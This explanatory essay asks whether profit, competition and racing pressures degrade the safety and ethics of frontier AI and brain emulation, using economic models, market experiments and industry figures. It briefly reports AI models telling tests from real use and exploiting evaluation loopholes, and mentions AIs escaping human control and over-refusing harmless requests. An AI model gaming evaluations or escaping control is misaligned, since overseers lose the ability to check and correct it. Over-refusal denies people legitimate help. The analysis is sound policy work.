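# Will Profit and Competition Shape the Quality and Ethics of Advanced AI and Brain Emulation?

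## What is being asked, and who builds these technologies

Profit-seeking companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They need investors to fund the work, and they compete for customers who can switch to a rival. Critics worry that these pressures will lead companies to sell systems that do not work as claimed, or that serve the buyer well but hurt somebody else. The same worry applies to brain emulation, the attempt to run a copy of a brain on a computer, because the few firms in that field also depend on private money.

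Transformative AI means AI, of any design, that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the systems on sale in 2026 general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing code to answering expert-level science questions. Whether they will become transformative is unsettled. The report considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, continues at recent rates or accelerates dramatically. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their day, talk as if they expect to build transformative AI. Dario Amodei, head of Claude's maker Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that powerful AI working with people "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", as Anews reported in *Anthropic shares rise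 over 30% in market debut* (2026).

Whole brain emulation means a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2013 study that divides the job into four parts: scan the brain, translate the scan into a model, run the model on a computer, and simulate a body and surroundings for it. A language model isn't copied from a particular brain, since its developer trains it on huge amounts of text until it gives useful answers. 80,000 Hours still counts emulation as transformative AI, because an operator could copy digital people or run them faster, and they would probably bring rapid economic growth. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a co-author of a long technical survey of the field,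 forecasts the first emulation within the next few decades.

Either technology could fail on quality or ethics. Quality is whether the product works safely and as claimed, and ethics is whether the company treats users, outsiders and the system itself rightly. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files fails on quality. An assistant that writes flawless scam emails for anyone who pays is an ethical failure, even though it is a good product in the narrow sense.

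With brain emulation, quality and ethics can conflict. The more a copy behaves like the scanned person, the better the product, but also the stronger the case that it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. 80,000 Hours warns that emulation could create artificial sentience. Buyers have much more reason to demand a copy that works than to ask about its welfare.

### Three claims and a counterclaim

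"Profit will corrupt AI" bundles together three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The greed claim is about executives' character, namely that they knowingly trade other people's safety for money. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. Stakes that large create a temptation but don't establish that the founders make that trade. The founders also have a lot to lose if a disaster sinks the company.

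The claim about competition does not depend on anyone having bad character. A decent executive may still cut tests short if delaying a release would mean losing customers to a faster rival. NPR reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad. His statement is weak evidence, because an executive who wanted to cut corners anyway would have good reason to blame his rivals.

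The investor claim is that executives would choose caution, but the people who finance the company overrule them. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised the question of whether this would happen there. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company. He was making a prediction, not describing a case that had already happened.

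The claims are separate. A greedy founder who owns a monopoly outright has no rivals or outside investors, but may still sell dangerous products. Charities have no shareholders, but even those with kindly directors could skimp on testing if they were racing to make the same discovery first.

The claims also predict different things. If greed is the problem, companies under the same pressure should behave differently depending on who runs them. If competition is the problem, standards should slip when a rival gets close, whoever is in charge. If investors are the problem, behaviour should change with ownership, for instance after a large funding round. The remedies differ too, because new management does nothing about competition between companies, and a rule that binds all rivals equally does little about a board that answers to impatient shareholders.

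A counterclaim to all three is that some executives seek public goods and have the power to act on that aim. It fails if either the motive or the power is missing.

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI believing it was not on a path to develop AI safely. As the shares began trading, Amodei also promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure. That promise required no sacrifice, and he made it on a day when he wanted the public's trust. Leaving OpenAI required more sacrifice and so is stronger evidence of motive, though the founders left to start a direct competitor, which added another company to the race.

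Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This legal form gives the directors some power to act on that purpose, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

### When a firm pays for a safeguard

A small piece of arithmetic makes these claims easier to compare. Suppose a safeguard, say an extra round of testing, costs C. It lowers the probability of an accident by d, and the accident would do harm worth H. On average, then, the safeguard prevents d × H of harm. The firm, however, pays for only part of the damage its product causes, through lost sales, damages or fines. Call that fraction s, the share of harm borne. A firm that looks only at its own accounts pays for the safeguard when

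C < d × s × H.

A safeguard that costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by 2 percentage points saves 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million in expected harm. That is five times its cost, so society should want it. A firm that bears 10% of the harm saves only $10 million, so it skips the safeguard. The firm buys it only if its share of the harm, s, exceeds C ÷ (d × H), where C is the safeguard's cost, d is the reduction in the chance of an accident, and H is the harm an accident would cause. Here that threshold is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. With s at 10%, the firm skips every safeguard of this strength that costs between $10 million and $100 million, although each is worth having for society.

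One reason s might be so low is externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals who use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, and attackers who use it to break into computers. The victims may not be customers of the developer, in which case they can't respond by cancelling a subscription. The law can make the developer pay anyway, but Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, and only a few jurisdictions were making some practices legal requirements.

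The other reason is hidden quality, which is a property of a product, such as safety, that the buyer cannot check before or even after buying. A company buying a model can find out in an afternoon whether it writes decent code, but has no practical way to find out whether it will do something disastrous once in a million conversations. Buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will pay both the same price, so the careful developer gets no extra sales for its $20 million.

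In AI, the seller also has trouble checking the product. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release can miss a dangerous capability. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, quoted by NPR, that there is no assurance its safeguards will be adequate.

This matters for the rule because d and H are guesses. If the executives in the example believe the safeguard cuts the risk by 1 point when it actually cuts it by 2, the break-even share doubles to 40%. Someone who honestly underestimates the danger can therefore make the same decision as someone who understands it but puts profit first.

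Competition can raise C, the safeguard's cost to the firm. Suppose the extra testing delays the release and the firm loses $60 million of profit to a rival. The safeguard now costs the firm $80 million, so it is profitable only if the firm bears more than 80% of the harm. Society loses much less than $60 million from the delay, because much of the profit the firm loses goes to the rival.

The counterclaim fits in as well. Let w be the weight an executive gives to a dollar of harm that falls on others, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as a dollar of the firm's own). She pays when

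C < d × [s + w(1 − s)] × H.

In the original example, with s at 10%, she buys the safeguard once w exceeds one-ninth (about 11%), which requires only mild concern for strangers. Once the rival has pushed C up to $80 million, w must exceed about 78%. That requires exceptional concern for strangers, and her investors have to let her act on it.

If a company mistreats an emulated mind and neither customers nor courts object, s is zero. The right-hand side of the firm's version of the rule is then also zero, so the firm will not pay for even the cheapest protection.

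### The AI industry in late 2026

The large sums at stake in AI directly affect how much a delay costs. According to Anews, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

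Its accounts also show a net loss of $104 billion over the nine months, but about $94.3 billion of that reflects changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes (loans that the lender can swap for shares), which rose in value as the company did. WGCU reports a better measure of the underlying business, an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

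Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months. At its third-quarter pace, it would bring in $68 billion in a year. The company therefore has to keep growing or keep raising money to meet these commitments, which would make a long pause for safety awkward at almost any time.

OpenAI is under more financial pressure. Its third-quarter revenue rose by about half from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss was even larger, at $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays reports from CNBC and others.

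Investors still put $15 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The company had hoped for up to $30 billion and had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* relays a claim that growth then stalled, with annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than in September and nearly 20% below the internal outlook. This was reportedly due in large part to the lacklustre debut of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. The claim rests on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify it. If the claim is right, customers can punish disappointing quality within weeks when they can see it.

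The developers rely on companies that build data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running tally, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, with $720–740 billion planned for the whole of 2026. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash in the quarter than their businesses brought in, and the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the quarterly reports, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. This complicates the claim about investors, because although they want profit, many of them seemed in the autumn of 2026 to want less spending on AI, which would slow its developers down.

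### The brain-emulation field

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the project page of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the technical survey behind the Asimov Press essay. The people who focus specifically on emulation would fit in a single workshop room, according to the report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The summary estimates that basic neuroscience worldwide received roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, spread across many small academic grants. The four data-centre builders spend $0.5 billion about every five hours at their third-quarter pace.

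Neighbouring fields that are easy to confuse with emulation receive more money. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion in financing for 31 makers of brain-computer interfaces, devices that read from or stimulate a living brain. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, with money from private donors. The team will train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026), rather than copy a brain neuron by neuron.

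Real emulation would be expensive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, and $1 billion or more for a mouse. For a human brain, it describes a possible coalition of governments, donors and industry with over $10 billion, in about a decade or later. Such estimates can change a lot in a short time. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that human checking of a full mouse wiring map would cost $7–21 billion, on top of $200–300 million for imaging. The Asimov Press essay now describes a path to the whole map for $100 million in about five years, largely because software can do much of the checking, though nobody has yet produced one at that price.

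The best-known company in the field is Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up whose website promises *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. In March 2026 it said it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the published code builds on a 2024 paper in *Nature*, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders therefore could not check the part that made the announcement newsworthy.

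Eon's investors may not be much better able than its customers to judge the quality of its work. When Untapped Ventures announced that it had joined a $3.5 million seed round led by the technology company Protocol Labs, it wrote that scientists had recently completed a map of a mouse brain with some 75 million neurons. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists the first mouse wiring map among the projects that still await funding.

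The same investor says Eon aims for a complete mouse emulation within two years. A $1 billion mouse project would cost nearly 300 times the seed round. Untapped Ventures expects AI to cut the cost of checking the maps a thousandfold. If it doesn't, Eon will have to raise more money from investors, probably several times, before it completes the emulation.

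## How competition affects product quality and business conduct

Competition usually improves what buyers can see. If a coding assistant is slow or writes bad code, its users notice within days and can move to a rival, so every developer has a reason to fix such faults. In the safeguard rule, C < d × s × H, the threat of losing customers raises s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. But customers leave only over faults they notice and care about, so the threat is weak where quality is hidden or the harm falls on others.

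### Quality that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof explained how hidden quality affects a market in a 1970 article about second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and half are "lemons". A sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. No owner of a sound car will sell at that price, so the sound cars leave the market. Once buyers realise that only lemons remain, they offer no more than $4,000. Each sound car that goes unsold is a loss of $2,000, the difference between what it is worth to the buyer and to the owner.

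An AI developer that has paid $20 million for extra testing is like someone selling a sound car to buyers who can't tell it from a bad one. More competitors make that developer's position harder, because any of them can skip the tests and charge less, and buyers will see only the lower price.

Sellers can escape this trap if their customers come back. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a reputation works like a bond, a sum of money that the seller forfeits by cheating. Suppose a firm earns a margin of m a year above the cost of supplying good quality. It could save K once by skimping, after which its customers would find out and never return. At an interest rate of r, a margin of m every year is worth m ÷ r today, so the firm stays honest as long as

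m ÷ r > K.

With a margin of $10 million a year and interest at 10%, the bond is worth $100 million, enough to deter a firm from skimping to save $50 million. If rivals force prices down until the margin is $2 million, the bond shrinks to $20 million and skimping becomes profitable. Honest selling therefore requires prices that stay above cost. To explain why rivals don't compete the whole margin away, Klein and Leffler argue that firms spend it on brand names, advertising and other assets that become worthless once customers catch the firm cheating.

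The bond also depends on customers finding out about the skimping. If they discover one case in five, the firm loses on average only a fifth of its bond each time it skimps. And if the harm falls on people other than the customers, customers may have no reason to leave even when they know about it.

OpenAI is losing money, so it has no profit margin to forfeit today. Investors still value it at over a trillion dollars because they expect profits later, and a scandal could wipe out much of that value. By Klein and Leffler's logic, this gives OpenAI a strong reason not to skimp on quality, but only while its executives expect to be around to collect the profits. A company that fears running out of money next year has less reason to protect its reputation for the year after.

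A firm may choose the wrong quality even when buyers can observe it. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a firm with some power over its price chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, who is undecided about buying. Suppose a safer model is worth an extra $50 a month to a hospital and $5 to a start-up, and costs the developer an extra $20 per customer. With equal numbers of each, the average benefit is $27.50, which exceeds the cost, so the improvement is worth making. But the hospitals will subscribe anyway, while the start-ups are close to leaving. A developer that charges everyone the same price can raise it by only $5 before losing the start-ups, so it may well not make the improvement. Competition can help or hurt, depending on which customers it makes more likely to leave.

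### Shleifer's alternative to greed

So far the firm's owner has cared only about money. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) starts with an owner who would like to behave well. It treats ethical behaviour as a normal good, the economists' term for something people buy more of as their incomes rise.

The process begins when one firm cuts its costs through a practice that most people condemn, such as employing children. The firm lowers its prices, and its rivals have to lower theirs too. Their profits fall, so their owners have less to spend on everything, including behaving well. Some of them start employing children too, and prices fall again. If the market leaves no profit to spare, any firm that still refuses goes bankrupt.

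The earlier examples treated w, the weight an executive gives to harm to others, as a fixed trait. If Shleifer is right, w falls when profits fall, so the same executive might pay for a safeguard in a good year and refuse it in a bad one.

His other examples are corruption, high executive pay, manipulated accounts and the commercial activities of universities. He distinguishes bribes that lower a firm's costs from bribes that raise them. An importer who bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff can undercut honest importers, so competition spreads this kind of bribe, and neither party has a reason to report it. An official who demands extra money for a permit raises the firm's costs, so the firm has a reason to complain. Competition between firms therefore spreads misconduct only when it gives one firm an advantage over another.

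The example of manipulated accounts is about competition for capital. During the technology bubble, many young firms funded their operations by issuing shares, which they could sell at a higher price if they reported flattering earnings. Shleifer suggests that some of them might not have survived without creative accounting.

He doubts that customers will end such practices, since in the short run people want cheaper shoes and most don't care who makes them. Protest works better against a company like Nike, whose famous name brings in enough profit to pay for better conduct. Regulation often fails where the state is weak. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour. This is a weaker reason for optimism if the harm done in the meantime is irreversible.

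Shleifer offers examples and a mechanism but no measurements, and in several of his examples greedy managers would act exactly like hard-pressed ones. But his argument, unlike an explanation based on greed alone, implies that a developer with ample profits should take more care than an equally well-meaning one struggling to stay in business.

Other theorists disagree with him. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, conclude from their model that intense competition does not crowd out ethics among suppliers who judge an act by its consequences. Tough competition makes it easier to win a customer by compromising on ethics, but thin margins make each customer less valuable, so the two pressures might cancel out. Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms resist misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes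 an emotional response.

Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, even though it leaves those of other profitable suppliers unchanged. This exception matters for AI if some executives at AI companies really do hold themselves to higher standards than their rivals, because competition may lower those standards.

### Experiments on people

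Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether markets weaken moral restraint by offering people in Bonn money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory no longer needed them. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% agreed to let a mouse die for €10 or less, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

Others took part in a market where a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 72% were willing to trade. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were willing, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10.

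The University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), gives Falk's explanation that people in a market with many traders can tell themselves somebody else will make the deal if they don't. An AI executive can make the same excuse about a dangerous product. Szech added that the market made little difference to decisions about goods with no moral significance, which people don't need to excuse.

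The experiment is weaker evidence about competition than it seems. The figure rose from 46% to 72% when people bargained in pairs, where no seller had a rival, and by only 4 more points in the larger market.

The comparison also had a problem, because people who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price that each seller would accept in any round, so a seller who refused in nine rounds and agreed in the tenth counted as willing.

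Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested the effects of market interaction and repetition separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in pairs and others decided individually, and within each group some made the choice once and others ten times. They reproduced the original gap between one-off individual decisions and repeated trading, but found that repetition rather than the market had caused it.

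This doesn't entirely clear companies of suspicion, because they face repeated choices too. At every release, a developer has to decide whether to delay for safety, and skipping a necessary delay once is enough to put a dangerous model on sale.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) avoided relying on any one experiment by inviting research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They picked 50 of the 95 submissions at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these designs, about 400 to each, with or without competition.

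The designs differed widely. In one, researchers paid people 10 pence for each puzzle they claimed to have solved and measured how much they exaggerated. The competitive version added a 70-pence bonus for claiming more than a random opponent. In another, the competitors did a tedious task for a £10 prize that went to the best of 25 players. The researchers then measured how much of a separate 50 pence each person gave to charity.

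Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve and we compare one random person from each condition, the person without competition would behave better about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

Results also varied across the designs. Seven gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two that it made them behave better, and the other 36 gave neither. Huber and colleagues estimate that the effect in a single new design could plausibly range from a harm of 0.48 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.31. A single striking experiment, such as the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher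 for quality showed no clear effect.

In these experiments, people competed online with strangers for small sums. They did not face the pressure Shleifer describes, that behaving well could bankrupt them. The results show that competition alone does little to change how ordinary people treat others. This makes it unlikely that facing a rival would quickly corrupt an executive's character, but the experiments didn't test what she would do if she could lose her company by behaving well.

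### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and leaves the testing to licensed private garages. Drivers want their cars to pass even if the pollution harms other people. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one and compared pass rates, adjusting for the cars' mileage, model and age, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

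Each additional station nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher in the raw data and 0.09 points higher after these adjustments. The number is small partly because 93% of cars pass. Out of 100,000 cars, about 7,000 fail. With one more station nearby, about 70 of those would pass, or one in every 100 cars that should fail.

Stations in crowded areas could be lenient for reasons other than competition, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked separately at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. These stations have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.

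Competition also increased leniency significantly more for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes by disconnecting the battery, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The state allowed two incomplete checks on cars built up to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass this way. None of this evidence is as strong as a randomised experiment, but it is hard to explain without competition for customers.

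Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year, and a regular customer's repairs could bring in over $2,000 a year, far more than the test fee. New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, which fits Shleifer's argument. Owners of luxury cars were much less likely to switch garages, and competition had little effect on whether their cars passed. This fits Spence's point that firms adjust quality for the customers who might leave.

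The number of rivals accounts for only some of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. By comparison, the effect of each extra rival, one car in 100, is modest. The larger problem seems to be that drivers choose and pay their own inspectors.

The comparison with AI is limited in two ways. Because their prices were fixed, the garages had little to compete on besides leniency, whereas AI developers can cut prices or improve their models without hurting anyone. The garages' customers also knew what they were getting, which AI customers may not. The closest parallel is therefore with the testing of AI systems. A developer that chooses and pays an outside firm to test its model for safety is in much the same position as a driver choosing a garage.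 Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case from a study by Becker and Milbourn, in which bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market, because bond issuers pay for their own ratings.

### One AI provider and its competing customers

Many businesses buy access to a language model and build a product on top of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells this access to several competing firms. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation.

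The agencies bear all the costs of such accidents, through lost reputation or fines, and the provider bears none directly. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more to spend on safety for its own use.
4. The firms compete, each choosing how much to sell.

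Everyone looks ahead when making decisions. For instance, a provider choosing its safety budget works out how much it will be able to charge for a safer model.

Safety spending buys training data that makes accidents rarer. If the provider collects n units of data and a firm collects k of its own, the firm's accident cost per unit sold is

b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here b is the size of the accident cost and β measures how fast extra data reduces it. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the provider's contribution, because general data suits a particular firm's work less well than its own data does. If a unit of data costs a firm λ, then a firm that does any safety work of its own brings the total, k + n^ρ, up to

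(β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)).

The important term is A, the profit a firm gains when its cost per unit falls. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors can afford to sell more trips. Some of its new customers come from other agencies, which is a gain for that agency but only a transfer within the industry. Each agency therefore has more reason to invest in safety than it would if the agencies acted together to maximise their joint profit.

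In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's A is (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 3.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.3. If β is also 1, the firms choose a safety level about 53% higher than the one that would maximise industry profit.

The firms in this example still spend slightly too little if travellers' gains from cheaper trips count as well. The best level is then about 58% above the industry's preferred one. If the firms' products are close substitutes, with γ at 0.8, they spend more than the best level. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, which he adds in an appendix. Counting that harm usually raises the best level, but it can lower it if much of it is harm that safety work cannot prevent.

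Adding competitors can also lower the level of safety that firms aim for. With γ at 0.5 and β at 1, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target safety level by about 17%, because each firm sells less and so has less to gain from cutting its accident costs. Tsoy likewise points out that competition gives firms a reason to outdo each other on safety but reduces the profits that make safety spending worthwhile.

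The provider, by contrast, wants a safer model only because firms will pay more for one. By the time it bargains over fees, it has already spent the money on safety, and it recovers only the part of the benefit that it can extract from each firm. If it has half the bargaining power, charges flat subscriptions and has a ρ of 0.5, and the firms do some safety work of their own, it collects roughly a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate their fees separately.

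Tsoy says only that the provider may underinvest, because another effect encourages it to invest more. An improvement to the shared model helps every firm that uses it, so the provider's return on safety work grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, it may do all the safety work itself. Tsoy also argues that competition between providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests, if customers find it hard to switch. But in his model, the provider decides on safety once, at the outset, and faces no release deadline or reward for being first.

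Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as safety data grows, and that the firm using the AI pays for them. These assumptions fit a chatbot that misstates a travel agency's cancellation terms, but neither fits an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because nobody can measure from past cases how often that happens and the agency couldn't pay for the damage. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes the product less useful. In practice, a developer may have to give up some usefulness for safety, for instance if a more cautious AI also refuses harmless requests.

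### Whether safety sells

Amodei is more optimistic about the same incentive. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites a Fortune interview in which he said Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He added that such models are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, customers will pay for safeguards, so a developer can be careful without an unusually generous executive or a strict regulator.

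A bank that uses a model to handle its customers' accounts will lose money if the model leaks records or ignores instructions, so it has good reason to pay for one that doesn't. Tsoy's provider charges higher fees for a safer model for this reason.

However, Amodei is describing his own customers while selling to them, and Anthropic's sales don't prove that businesses prefer models that are easier to control. Customers may have chosen its models because they write good code. A fair test would offer businesses two models of equal ability and price, one of which independent testers had found easier to control, and see which they bought. Even then, buyers could respond only to the faults the testers had found.

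A controllable model can also be unsafe, because to a business, control mostly means that the model does what the business tells it to do. A company that wants to flood a shopping site with fake reviews needs a model that follows instructions as reliably as the bank's does, and it regards a refusal as a defect. If another developer sells a model that won't refuse, the careful developer loses that sale, just as a strict garage loses the driver whose car it fails.

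## How the race to be first affects testing and safety work

In most markets a firm can profit in second place, but in a race whoever reaches the goal first takes most of the reward. If transformative AI is that kind of goal, a few months' lead could decide which company dominates the market for years. But if the winner's system escapes human control, everybody suffers, including the companies that lost.

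In the safeguard rule, C < d × s × H, a race raises the cost, C, because a month of extra testing loses a firm a month's sales and also reduces its chance at the prize. A race can also lower d, because one firm's safeguard does less to prevent a disaster that a rival is likely to cause anyway.

### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this as a simple game in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI if it ignored safety. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the game, points out that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, which assumes that the winner and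 losers suffer equally.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.4, and losing is worth nothing. The team with the higher score, capability minus safety, wins. If both choose full safety, A wins with −0.3 to B's −0.6, and there is no risk of disaster. But B can take the lead by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. A then has to cut its own safety, and B cuts again, until B has no safety left and scores 0.4. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.3, and it wins if ties go to the more capable team. A would also have won if neither team had cut safety, but the chance of disaster is now 70% instead of zero.

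The risk is lower if the teams mind losing less. Suppose B values a safe victory by A half as much as its own. If A keeps its safety at 0.6, B can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting A win. To beat A, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and winning at that level is also worth 0.3. B therefore gains nothing by undercutting A, and the risk is 40% instead of 70%.

More teams make the race closer. Suppose each team has a random capability between 0 and 1, every team can see the others' capabilities, and losing is again worth nothing. The winner's level of safety can then be no higher than its lead over the second-best team. With two teams, that lead averages one third, so the average risk is 67%. With five teams, it averages one sixth, and the average risk rises to 83%.

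Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can increase the danger. If neither of the two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, each settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%, compared with 67% when both teams know both capabilities. Teams that can see they are nearly level cut almost all safety precautions, and close races are common, since the gap between two random capabilities is below 0.5 three times in four.

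These percentages come from the rules of the game and don't measure how large the risk is in the real industry. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't slow down and see whether its rival does the same.

### Gan's model of three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race between frontier developers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power between serving customers (45% at full speed), research that makes models more capable (50%) and safety research (5%).

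Danger comes from using a capable model, which adds some risk every month, and from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means more months with risky models in use.

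A lab has to cut its research sharply to slow down much. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

The three labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. If all three arrive together, each wins a third of the time. A lab that arrives a year before the other two, which are tied, wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the final value of all three.

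Gan then works out how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, where a total of 0.12, for example, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts the month only if it removes at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, here 0.25%. Each lab counts only the danger to itself from its own research, which is a third of the total harm to the industry, so it demands three times as much danger reduction as the whole industry would, or 0.75%. The second term reflects competition for the prize. κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (50%), so the term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The two terms add up to about 8.3% a month.

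If a common rule set one research share for all the labs to maximise their joint value, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced risk by at least 0.25%, because no lab gains a lead when all of them slow equally. A racing lab would need a reduction 33 times as large.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
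| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
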